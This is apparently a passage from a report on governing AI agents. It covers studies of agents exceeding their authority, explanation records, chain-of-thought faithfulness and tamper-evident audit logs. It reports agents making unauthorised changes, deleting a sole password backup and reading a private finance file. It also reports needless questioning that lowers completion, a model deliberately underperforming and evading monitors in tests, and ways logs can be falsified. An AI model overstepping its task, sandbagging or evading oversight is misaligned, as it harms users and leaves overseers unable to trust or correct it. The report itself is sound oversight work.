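| Drafts before sending | It writes an email, and a clerk sends it | The agent's login has no permission to send |
| Trial run | It lists the records a merge would change before changing any | The software refuses a merge without a matching trial run |
| Recoverable deletion | Deleted records stay in a bin for 30 days | The agent cannot empty the bin |

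If the deployer only tells the agent to do a trial run first, that instruction is no stronger than any other line in the prompt. Recoverable deletion lets the company restore a record, but the company can still miss a payment while the record is gone.

The design of the product can matter more than the model. *Overeager Coding Agents* ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several coding products on the same scenarios. The model overstepped the task in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. Stopping to ask did not visibly reduce the work done. Across the models tested, OpenHands completed 74.8% of tasks and Claude Code 69.9%. The comparison is weaker because the study switched off the products' permission checks, which normally restrain Claude Code, and excluded OpenHands runs that timed out.

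### How often agents exceed their task

To count side effects, someone first has to decide what the user authorised. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the permitted changes, and software compared them with the changes the agent made:

*D = W \ (A ∪ B)*

*W* is the set of changes the agent made, *A* contains those the user authorised, and *B* contains minor bookkeeping changes, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. *D* contains the changes in *W* that are in neither *A* nor *B*. If the agent does exactly what the user asked, *D* is empty.

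Eleven models each attempted every task once, and 15.2% of the runs included at least one unauthorised change. In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's complaint about a technical fault. Four models sent the reply and then commented on an internal ticket about the same fault. A test that checked only for the reply would have counted those runs as successes.

Models made unauthorised changes most often when requests were ambiguous. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. Every model had instructions in its system prompt to ask a question in such cases, yet the models made a change without asking in 38.8% of runs. On clear requests, they made an unauthorised change in 8.4% of runs.

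A model's completion rate poorly predicted its side effects. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each completed about 88% of the tasks, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

These rates depend on a strict definition of authorisation, which rules out even the extra comment on the ticket that many colleagues would welcome. When three outside reviewers judged 106 of the changes, they reached a clear majority on only 78, and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. Counting only changes visible outside the organisation lowers the overall rate from 15.2% to 7.6%.

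Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, found a similar problem in newer models. They turned 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority into 286 tasks in ten fields, including finance, travel and healthcare. Each task had a permitted way to finish, but nothing blocked the forbidden action. Agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models in three kinds of agent software. In one task, a user wanted a quarterly target figure from the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside that workspace, read a private finance file, and ran out of steps before completing the task.

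Giving the models more time to reason made almost no difference. The rate of overstepping was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Zhang and colleagues also compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a malicious instruction planted in the environment, and in 23.5% of runs with only ordinary pressure. Defences against prompt injection would therefore leave much of this problem unsolved. The test may also understate the problem, because the software looked only for forbidden actions the researchers had listed in advance.

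Coding agents show the same pattern. In a scenario from *Overeager Coding Agents*, a user asks for a quick clean-up of a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the live system's passwords. Three of the four products tested deleted the backup. A less disruptive agent would have removed the two rubbish files and asked about the backup.

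Agents overstep less often when the prompt states what the user has authorised. In 76 Claude Code scenarios, removing that statement from otherwise identical prompts raised the rate of overstepping from 3.9% to 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6. For GLM-4.6, the difference shrank to 2.6 percentage points in a larger and more varied set of scenarios. A clerk who knows that the supplier list contains duplicates should therefore say what the agent may do with them, even though she can't foresee every other problem.

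Violation rates from different tests are hard to compare because some tests leave the agent a permitted way to succeed and others don't. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) pairs a slower permitted route with a tempting forbidden shortcut in each of 648 cases. In the 30 security tasks of *ScopeBench* (2026), the agent can reach its goal only by leaving the permitted area, so an obedient agent fails. Because this puts the agent under the greatest possible pressure, the resulting violation rate is an upper bound on the rate for agents that have a permitted alternative.

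### Asking without asking too much

An agent that doesn't know which supplier record is correct can ask the user. Shavit and colleagues suggest training or prompting agents to request clarification when they are uncertain, especially if the answer may change what they do. They also warn that frequent questions make an agent less useful and may require users to reveal sensitive preferences.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* measured this trade-off by adding one of two rules to the system prompt. Under the preview rule, the agent had to list all its intended changes before making any. Under the confirmation rule, it had to stop and ask before making a change that outsiders could see or changing an item the user hadn't named. The test used the 115 tasks that were ambiguous or had linked records. Each cell gives the share of runs with unauthorised changes, then the share of tasks completed.

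| Model | No extra rule | Preview | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3% / 95.7% | 13.0% / 91.3% | 5.2% / 79.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2% / 93.9% | 20.0% / 87.0% | 12.2% / 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3% / 97.4% | 13.0% / 95.7% | 7.0% / 84.3% |

The confirmation rule reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71%, but completion fell by 13–17 percentage points. The drop was larger on clear requests, because the benchmark counted all 45 ambiguous tasks as completed whatever the agent did. GPT-5.4 completed 65 of the 70 clear tasks without the rule and 46 with it.

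In this test nobody answered the agent's questions, so asking one could leave a task unfinished. A real user could reply and let the agent continue, so the lost completions are better understood as interruptions, though they become real failures when the user is away. The preview rule led to fewer lost completions, but it clearly reduced unauthorised changes only for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Both rules were only requests to the model, and some unauthorised changes remained in every case.

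A low rate of side effects can come from asking too often. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate in the main test, at 5.5%, but it asked needlessly in 17.3% of the clear tasks, more than any other model. Gemini 3 Flash asked needlessly in only 2.6% and completed the most tasks, but it made unauthorised changes in 12.4% of all its runs. A company comparing models should look at side effects, needless questions and task completion together.

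In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of runs in which they didn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for model, software, reasoning effort and field of work, but it may still reflect differences between the tasks in which agents asked and those in which they didn't. The simulated user always replied and refused any forbidden action the agent proposed, which real users often fail to do.

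An agent can decide whether to ask a question by checking whether any plausible answer would change its next step. Suppose it has an invoice to pay and finds two records for the same supplier. If both records have the same bank account, the agent can pay without knowing which one to keep and mention the duplicate in its daily summary. If the accounts differ, the answer determines where the money goes, so the agent should ask before paying.

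### When doing nothing causes harm

The least disruptive default treats inaction as safe. So does Turner and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, which defines the penalty for doing nothing as zero, whatever happens next. That is reasonable when waiting does no harm, but it often does. For example, an agent that maintains a web shop might notice that the server's disk is nearly full but leave the files alone because nobody asked it to move any. The shop might then stop taking orders an hour later.

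The agent should therefore compare the effects of each action with what is likely to happen if it waits for a person to respond. For the web shop, moving old log files to another disk is a small, reversible change, unlike deleting them. The agent should ask the administrator if it can reach them within ten minutes, but otherwise moving the files is less disruptive than letting the shop fail. An agent can use this reasoning to justify exceeding its authority, so the deployer should list the emergency actions it may take and leave the rest to people.

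### Merging, flagging or ignoring the duplicate

The invoice agent's three options have different consequences for the company:

| | Merge | Flag | Ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Reversible only if the software kept both records | Fully reversible | Nothing to reverse yet |
| People affected | The supplier and everyone who uses the list | One clerk | Nobody today |
| Money | Payments may go to the wrong account | None | The company may pay an invoice twice |
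| Data exposed | Payment notices may go to the wrong address | None | None |
| New access | None | None | None |

Flagging a problem is the least disruptive way to deal with it, but a note alone may not be enough. If the same invoice appears under two duplicate records and the agent keeps paying while the clerk is at lunch, she will read the note after the second payment. The agent should hold the affected invoices and pay the others.

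Before writing the note, the agent can compare tax numbers, addresses and past payments, since reading records it already has access to changes nothing. It can then ask the clerk a specific question, such as whether two records with the same tax number but different bank accounts belong to one supplier. If it finds forty duplicates, it should send her one list, with the suppliers whose invoices are due soonest at the top.

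The hold also needs a deadline, because the supplier may charge a late fee. A day before payment is due, the agent could pass the question to the clerk's manager. It should not choose an account itself, because a second record with a new account number may be forged.

If the clerk had asked the agent to merge duplicates, it would not need permission to merge these two, but it would still have to find out which bank account to keep. It could combine the payment histories, archive both original records and block payments to the supplier until the clerk confirmed the account by phone.

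## How can an agent's decisions be made understandable?

Suppose an auditor finds that the company paid €448 for a €400 order and asks why. The auditor may want to know what the agent did, how its instructions and the information it had led to the payment, or what computation inside the language model produced the request to the bank.

| Question | Evidence that could answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | The software's record of each tool call, and the bank's reply |
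| Why did the payment follow from its instructions and information? | The task, the documents the agent had read and the rule that allowed the payment |
| What happened inside the model? | Research into the model's internal workings |

Explainability by design means building an agent's software from the start to record the reasons for its actions in a form people can understand. If an agent makes a payment, a company with complete records can establish what the agent did and check whether its instructions and information justified the payment. But the company can't establish from the records why the model requested the payment, because even a good justification may have played no part in the model's output. Researchers might one day find out by examining a model's internal representations, but Shavit and colleagues described such methods as nascent in 2023.

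A complete record can still be hard to understand. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who drew up the ten principles for agents after the Singapore meeting, therefore distinguish auditability from legibility, which means that people can understand an agent's actions. An engineer could reconstruct the €448 payment from a log of 400 tool calls, but a clerk would learn little from the log.

### What to record while the agent works

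The record can begin with the agent's plan, which the software saves with the time before the agent acts so that nobody can later change it to fit the outcome. The clerk can also compare the plan with what the agent did. If the agent planned to hold every invoice that exceeded its order but then paid one, either it received new information, which the record should contain, or it made a mistake.

The record also needs a trace, which lists each tool call with its inputs and result. The software that carries out the calls should write the trace, because the model may describe a call incorrectly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a web-browsing agent's log listed three items as added to an online food order. The participant believed the log, but the shopping cart contained only two items.

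The record should name the source of each fact the agent used, such as the email or supplier record it copied an account number from. Shavit and colleagues add that showing users everything an agent receives from tools and other agents could help them notice when an outsider is trying to manipulate the agent.

The rule that permitted the action is the most reliable part of the explanation. If ordinary software allows a payment only after checking that the amount is below €500 and the invoice matches its order, those conditions are the actual cause of the approval, and anyone can rerun the check. The record should include the version of the rule, since the company may later change the limit.

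Finally, Shavit and colleagues consider it particularly important for deployers to give users an action ledger, a readable list of what the agent has done. A ledger covers many more actions than a person could approve, and it hardly slows the agent down. However, a user may overlook one changed bank account in a list of 200 matched invoices. Bengio and colleagues therefore want deployers to decide which consequential actions the software should point out to users as they happen. They report that a group of large Chinese developers has committed to doing this for critical operations.

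### A packet of evidence and a common format

*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining these parts in a Minimal Explanation Packet, which contains the explanation, the evidence behind it, and signs of how far people can rely on it. For an agent that books flights, the explanation is a trace that links each reasoning step to an action. The evidence includes the customer's request, the inputs and results of tool calls, and any changes to the agent's plan or memory. The signs of reliability include warnings about inconsistent behaviour and the results of replaying the task.

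To replay the €448 payment decision, a tester would give the agent the same invoice and order in a test environment with no connection to the bank. If the agent proposes the payment in only two of ten replays, the recorded reason probably doesn't determine what it does. If it proposes the payment every time, it is consistent but could be repeating the same mistake.

The packet specifies what to keep together but not which file format to use. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, is developing a format for agents. Its basic unit is the span, a record of a single operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define separate spans for creating an agent, running an agent, running a workflow and executing a tool. Honeycomb, a company that sells monitoring software, asks developers to add a conversation identifier, the agent's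 name and the type of operation to every span. Its software can then group the steps of one task even if several agents took part.

A common format helps when the invoice agent, the accounting system and the payment service come from different suppliers. But a span that records a payment call doesn't show why the company allowed the payment, so the deployer would have to add the rule that allowed it and the source of the account number.

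More detail can also make a record harder to use. According to the database company Greptime (2026), an earlier version of OpenTelemetry's conventions recorded each message as a separate event, which made long conversations difficult to search. OpenTelemetry later changed this, but its page still listed the agent conventions as in development, so a company that adopts them should expect some fields to change.

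### Why explaining a single prediction is not enough

Most established methods for explaining AI were made for models that give one output for one input. Two of the best known, LIME and SHAP, score how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. If a model flags an invoice as suspicious, they might show that a new account number contributed most.

Chaduvula and colleagues write such a prediction as *y = f(x)*, where *x* is the input and *y* the output. An agent instead produces a sequence:

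*τ = (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …, s_T)*

At each step *t*, *s* is the agent's internal state, *a* is its action and *o* is what it observes afterwards. *T* is the last step. If the agent misreads a supplier's name at step 3 and pays the wrong account at step 20, scoring each input to the payment call may show that the account number mattered, but not where the wrong number came from.

To compare the approaches, Chaduvula and colleagues first used LIME and SHAP on models that sorted job advertisements into IT and other work, the kind of task these methods were designed for. They changed the texts slightly and measured how similar the ranking of influential words remained, with 1 meaning identical. The rankings were fairly stable, scoring 0.86 for a simple statistical model and 0.61 for a small neural network.

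They then examined agents on two benchmarks, one of airline customer service and one of web research. The language model GPT-5 checked the trace of each run for six kinds of problem, such as choosing the wrong tool or losing track of the current state of the task. It was not told whether the agent had succeeded. In the 50 airline tasks, it found that the agent had lost track of the state in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Agents succeeded in 37.5% of runs with this problem and 73.5% of runs without it.

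In a third experiment, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no values, one for each kind of problem, and used SHAP to explain a model that predicted success from them. SHAP ranked losing track among the most influential problems overall, but it could not identify the step at which a particular run went wrong, which someone has to find by looking at the trace.

This is a good reason to record traces, but the results are weaker evidence that trace-based explanations are correct. The percentages imply that GPT-5 found lost tracking in only 16 airline runs, ten failed and six successful. With so few runs and six kinds of problem, one kind could stand out partly by chance. The paper also lists 28 successful airline runs, but its percentages imply 31. It doesn't measure how often GPT-5 identified the real cause of a failure, or whether GPT-5's findings helped people supervise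 agents better.

### Turning a long trace into a readable account

A language model can summarize an agent's trace, but the summary may be unfaithful to it. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) tested such summaries on agents that answered questions with tools such as web search and a calculator. Human evaluators judged 46% of 26 summaries unfaithful to the trace, even though 73% seemed reasonably complete. A reader who sees only the summary may therefore not notice its errors.

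Their alternative divides the agent's goal into separate requirements. For each requirement *r* at step *t*, the software records three yes-or-no values:

- *βₜ(r)*: does the agent's next action treat the requirement as settled?
- *εₜⁱⁿᵗ(r)*: does something the agent itself wrote support that?
- *εₜᵉˣᵗ(r)*: does something a tool returned support it?

A language model suggests the values and must point to the place in the trace that supports each "yes". Ordinary software rejects suggestions without valid support, then compares the three values. If an agent acts as though a requirement is settled but neither kind of evidence exists, the software labels the step "ungrounded". It also detects when an agent continues as though necessary information were missing after a tool has returned it.

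Suppose an invoice agent may pay only if the account number belongs to the supplier. It writes "account verified" and pays without looking up the account. The agent has acted as if the requirement were met, supported only by its own text and not by any tool result. Vineis and colleagues call this case "self grounded" and count it as consistent. That may be reasonable for a general knowledge question, but a company should treat it as a warning when money is involved.

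Human evaluators found none of the 32 summaries produced by the full method unfaithful and rated 97% of them positively overall, compared with 31% of the direct summaries. Among the direct summaries rated by both people and a second language model, the model rated 83% positively overall, while people rated 22% positively. A company shouldn't rely on a second model to approve explanations unless it has compared that model's ratings with people's. The tests covered only question-answering tasks, and the full method can explain only what the software has logged.

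### Why the agent's own account can be invented

After the PocketOS deletion, the agent wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated. Such a text may not be reliable evidence of why the agent acted. Shavit and colleagues warn that asking an agent to justify its behaviour afterwards is likely to produce confabulated reasoning, meaning a plausible but invented account.

When asked why it took an action, a language model generates new text from the text it has in front of it. It has no separate record of the computation that led to the action. If the conversation contains an invoice with a delivery charge and the finance manager asks why the agent paid too much, the agent may cite the delivery charge whether or not it influenced the payment. The wording of the question also affects the answer. Asking "Why did you ignore the limit?" can lead the agent to apologize for ignoring the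 limit, even if it never received one.

The company can test whether the agent's explanation for a payment adds anything to the log by giving the log to a different model and asking why the agent paid. If that model gives the same explanation, the agent's explanation contains nothing that a reader couldn't have guessed from the log. It may still suggest where to look, but someone has to check it against the records.

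### The chain of thought as an explanation

A chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, has an advantage over a later justification because it comes before the action and can influence it. Shavit and colleagues called it a convenient source of truth, but cited early evidence that models don't always rely on it. A chain of thought can also run to thousands of words per action, which few users would read.

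Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. They often test this by adding a hint to a question and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models often mentioned hints in less than 20% of the cases where they had relied on them.

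The rate depends strongly on the kind of hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A company that tested its agent only with misleading information could conclude that the agent reports nearly everything that influences it, when it omits most of the useful information. Puzzles with planted hints differ from office work, and newer models may behave differently, so these rates don't transfer to the invoice agent.

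Another test is to cut the chain of thought short or insert a mistake, then see whether the answer changes. If the agent's reasoning says that the contract permits a delivery charge, a tester could change "permits" to "forbids". An agent that still pays the charge was probably not relying on that sentence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted errors like this and concluded that the role of the chain of thought depends on the difficulty of the task. One test on one kind of invoice therefore can't show whether the agent's reasoning is reliable in general.

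Even an incomplete chain of thought can help people detect misconduct. If a model writes "I will hide this transfer from the manager", a reader can see the planned deception even if the model leaves out other parts of its reasoning. Monitorability is the degree to which someone can detect such behaviour by reading the chain of thought.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The model card, quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease"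 in monitorability from previous models.

These results mostly concern what Astra can do when instructed to evade monitoring. OpenAI also reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that it has found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. An accidental overpayment by an agent running on Astra might still be easy to spot in its chain of thought. But finding nothing suspicious there is now less reassuring, and OpenAI wants auditing methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

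Models' reasoning may become less readable. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers. A Transformer is the type of neural network behind most language models, and a looped one reuses some of its layers, so it can do more computation without writing more text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further. Shavit and colleagues warned in 2023 that more efficient forms of reasoning might be unreadable to people. A company that bases its explanations on tool calls, sources and rules can still provide them if the model's reasoning becomes unreadable.

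### Do explanations help people catch errors?

The fruit fly analysis showed that an agent's output can look right when its method is wrong, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch errors. But showing people how the agent worked doesn't always help.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three 12-participant studies with Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-browsing agent. The first used the existing display, which lists the agent's steps with summaries and screenshots. Participants found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors with large effects. One task was to calculate how much a family of four would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of day tickets. In ten of twelve attempts, the participant and the agent together reached the wrong answer.

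The second study compared three shorter displays by asking participants to decide whether the agent's answer was correct. They found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a display that compared the answer with the requirements of the task. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A flowchart might show, for example, that the agent looked up the ticket prices and multiplied them by four visits, but not that it had used the wrong price for the two-year-old.

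The third study tested a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers measured its effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

| Measure | Effect of the new interface (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Time needed to find errors | −0.65 |
| Accuracy of the final judgement | 0.18 |
| Confidence in the agent when participants missed an error | 0.85 |

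Participants found errors faster, but their judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit for accuracy. Confidence was a poor guide to how well people supervised the agent, as was the sense of control in Yan's study.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who completed programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite containing a defect. Participants readily identified the visible failures, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks and remained highly confident. They missed these defects because they made only general checks of their own, ran no test that could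 have exposed the defect, or misread the evidence when they had it.

At the invoice company, a general check would be opening the invoice to see that it looks genuine, but a forged invoice would pass. Comparing its account number with the one on file could reveal the forgery, and software can do this for every invoice. If the software displays a mismatch as a failed check, the clerk is likely to notice a defect she would probably have missed otherwise. Neither study tested this for payments, but it is a more promising use of an explanation than a longer description of the agent's reasoning.

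### An explanation record for one payment

The record below covers the €448 payment. The company's rules require a manager's approval because the invoice exceeds its order by 12%.

| Statement | Evidence | How far someone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| At 9:02, the clerk asked the agent to pay this week's invoices. | Saved message | Fully |
| At 9:03, the agent planned to pay matching invoices and refer the others to a manager. | Saved plan | Fully |
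| The invoice is for €448 and the order for €400. | Invoice file and accounting system | Fully |
| The extra €48 is a permitted delivery charge. | A line on the invoice | Partly: the invoice lists the charge, but the agent did not open the contract |
| The account number comes from the supplier's record and has not changed for two years. | Change history | Fully |
| The company has not already paid this invoice. | A search by invoice number, with no results | Partly: the search would miss a payment recorded under another number |
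| The invoice exceeded the order, so a manager had to approve the payment. | Approval rule and the software's calculation | Fully |
| At 11:20, the manager's login approved €448 to this account. | Approval record | Fully, if nobody has altered the record |
| At 11:21, the bank accepted the payment. | Bank's reply | Fully |
| The agent proposed the payment because the delivery charge explained the difference. | Chain of thought | Not at all: it rests on the model's word |
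| The agent considered fraud unlikely. | Chain of thought | Not at all: it rests on the model's word |

The manager should receive a much shorter version before she approves anything: "This invoice is €48 above its order. It lists a delivery charge, which nobody has checked against the contract." This shows her the agent's unverified assumption and what to check. The full record can be one click away.

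The auditor can establish from the full record that the company followed its own approval rule and that nobody compared the delivery charge with the contract. The model's stated reason is harder to assess. The company could remove the delivery charge from a copy of the invoice, leave the total at €448 and run the agent twenty times in a test environment. If the agent still proposed the payment nearly every time, the charge was probably not why it did so. But a model's output can vary between runs, so the test would show only how the agent tends to behave, and the reason for the original payment would remain uncertain.

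## How can it be proved who authorised an action and what the agent did?

The record of the €448 payment lists an approval at 11:20 from the manager's login. If the invoice turns out to be forged, the manager may deny approving the payment. A readable explanation of the payment won't prove that she did, because she can say that someone else used her login or edited the record afterwards.

Non-repudiation requires evidence that defeats such a denial, and people other than the manager may also dispute what happened. The software firm that deployed the agent may deny that the agent sent the payment, the bank may say it received a request for a different amount, and a supplier may accuse the company of changing its log before showing it to anyone.

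*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) gives a formal definition for agents. For every action of a kind chosen in advance, the record must contain an entry that binds together:

- the identity of the agent that acted,
- the inputs and outputs of the action at the time,
- the action's position in the session.

If anyone, including the agent or its operator, later denies or changes an entry in the log of the agent's actions, a verifier must be able to locate the altered entry and reject it. This requirement covers what the agent did. To prove who authorised a payment, for example, a company also needs an entry that ties the approval to a person and to that exact payment.

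### From an ordinary log to an independent witness

| Record | What it adds | Denial it defeats | What someone could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary log | A list of events with times | "I don't remember any such payment" | Edit or delete any entry |
| Tamper-evident log | Links between entries that expose later changes | "Someone edited that one entry" | Rewrite all the entries, or leave an event out |
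| Signed record | Evidence that a particular key signed this exact content | "I approved a different amount" | Sign a false version, if they control the key |
| Signed record with an independent witness | A copy or fingerprint that the company can't change | "The company rewrote everything last week" | Leave an event out before the witness receives it |

An ordinary log is enough as long as everyone trusts the people who keep it. But it is weak evidence in a dispute between the manager and the IT department, because the department's administrators can edit it.

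### How the links work

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different records with the same one. In a tamper-evident log, each record can include the hash of the record before it, which links the records into a chain. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, a proposed log format for agents, gives the formula:

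*prev_hash(N) = hex(SHA-256(JCS(record(N − 1))))*

JCS puts a record into a standard form, so two programs that store its fields in different orders get the same hash. SHA-256 computes the hash, and "hex" means it is written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Content | Hash of the previous record | This record's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
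| 1 | 9:02: the clerk asks the agent to pay this week's invoices | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 11:20: the manager approves €448 to the account ending 7731 | 7c1e | b93a |
| 3 | 11:21: the agent's software asks the bank to pay €448 to that account | b93a | 05f2 |
| 4 | 11:21: the bank accepts the payment | 05f2 | e6d8 |

Suppose an administrator changes the account in record 2 to one ending 0926. The record's hash changes from b93a to 31ac, but record 3 still contains b93a, so anyone who recalculates the hashes will notice. If he puts 31ac into record 3, that record's hash changes too and no longer matches the value in record 4. To hide the change, he has to recalculate the rest of the chain, which software can do quickly even for millions of records.

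The chain exposes him only if someone else has kept a later hash. An auditor who wrote down e6d8 on the evening of the payment can see that the rewritten chain ends in a different value. Without that note, the rewritten chain passes every check. The last record is the least protected because no later record contains its hash, so deleting it breaks no link. Sharif's format closes each session with a count of the records and a hash computed from all the earlier hashes. He recommends storing that final hash in a separate system.

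When the software writes a record also matters, because only a record written before a payment can show that a check came first. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif requires a record before any payment and expects another after it.

### What signatures add

A person or program signs a record with a private key that nobody else should have. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which becomes invalid if even one character of the record changes.

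The manager should sign the amount, the account number, the invoice number and the time at which her approval expires. The administrator can still change record 2 and recalculate all the hashes, but he can't produce her signature for the new account. She also can't credibly say that she approved a different amount.

The agent's runtime, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, signs record 3 with its own key. This signature makes it hard for the software firm to deny that its agent sent the request. If the auditor finds a payment with the runtime's signature but no approval from the manager, the approval gate probably failed.

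Signatures add little if one person can use all the keys. If the IT department keeps the manager's key on the same server as the log, an administrator can change the record, sign it again in her name and rebuild the hash chain, and every signature and hash will be valid. Her key should be on a device that only she controls. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) also keep the log and its signing key away from every tool the agent can call, since an agent could otherwise rewrite its own transcript.

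Sharif's format is better at revealing tampering than at proving who approved an action. Signatures are optional, and there is no field for an approver's own signature. His sample session is a £500 transfer in six records: the start, a sanctions check, its result, the decision to pay, the payment and the close. None of the records is signed, and the agent itself decides to pay. An auditor could detect a later edit to these records, but could not use them to prove that a person authorised the transfer.

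### Why an outsider has to hold part of the evidence

Someone who controls the whole log and all its keys can still rewrite it. To detect this, the company can send the hash of its latest record to an outside timestamping service every evening, and the service returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. If an administrator rewrites those records the next day, their final hash will no longer match the signed one, but he can change newer records unnoticed until that evening. The company could therefore have large payments timestamped immediately, which takes 50 to 200 milliseconds each by Sharif's estimate.

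Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose using a transparency log, a list to which an independent service can only add entries. The service issues a receipt for each signed record and must give every reader the same history, so that the company can't show its auditor one version and a supplier another. Once the service has issued a receipt, nobody can credibly deny that the record existed with that content at that time. An attacker might compromise the service, so Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest registering records with several services when that risk matters.

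A witness can only preserve the records it receives. If the agent's software never records a payment, all the hashes, signatures and receipts remain valid. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no amount of checking can make up for this. For example, an agent might make two approved payments in March, then two approved payments and one unapproved payment in April. If its software leaves out the unapproved payment and writes identical logs for both months, an auditor who reads only those logs has to reach the same conclusion about both. She therefore cannot establish from them that a manager approved every payment.

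Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues whose results are consistent with the proof. Dai's team omitted or invented 28 events in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log detected none of these falsifications, while a log kept outside the agent's software detected all of them.

The company's bank statement is already an outside record of its payments. The company should compare it with the log in both directions, to find payments missing from the log and logged payments that may never have happened. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving an agent's request issue a receipt, which would extend this kind of check to services that don't send statements, provided they cooperate. Kuehlewind and Birkholz concede that their own architecture doesn't help when a service refuses to record what happened, or when all the parties collude.

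### Settling the dispute over €40,000

If a manager denies having approved a €40,000 payment to an unknown firm, the auditor first checks the bank's copy of the payment request, which the agent's runtime signed, and then looks for the approval.

| What the auditor finds | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| A signature from the manager's key for this amount and account, with an outside timestamp from before the payment | Someone used her key to approve this payment |
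| No approval in a complete approval log that another department keeps | The payment broke the company's rule |
| No approval, but the approval log for that hour is lost | Nothing about the approval: it may be missing only from the records |
| An approval that only the agent's own software recorded | The software registered a confirmation under her account |

Zhao works through similar situations with an agent that emails documents, and finds that records can refute a general statement more easily than they can support it. If the approval log is complete, one unapproved payment above €500 refutes the statement that a manager approves every such payment. To support the statement, the auditor needs evidence that she has found every payment above €500, and an approval for each. If some of that evidence is missing, Zhao calls the statement undecidable. He would report a lost log separately, as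 a failure of record-keeping.

The last row of the table is weak because the software that needed permission also wrote the evidence that it was given. A stronger design uses an authorisation server, a separate system that issues permissions. The manager signs in to it and approves a payment of €40,000 to one account. The server then issues a grant for that payment only, and the payment software cannot continue without the grant. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build such controls for agents from existing login and permission standards. According to Zhao, the document that replaced it in September 2026 states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization".

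### A separate identity for every agent

A company can't prove who authorised an action or what an agent did if it can't tell its agents and employees apart. Many companies use service accounts, which are logins for software rather than for a person. Letting several programs share one account is quicker than setting up an account for each, but the log then shows only which account acted.

In one of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed log contains three emails, but the mail server recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth email without logging it, the log may have lost the entry, or a colleague may have used the account. The valid signatures on the three logged emails don't help determine which of these happened. If the invoice agent and six clerks shared a login at the bank, the bank could prove only that someone with the password had made a payment. The company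 also couldn't block the agent without locking out the clerks.

Giving each agent its own identity takes some work. According to figures cited in *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026), companies have more than 80 machine identities, including agents, service accounts and access keys, for every human one. Agents add to the number quickly because they can start sub-agents that exist for only a few minutes.

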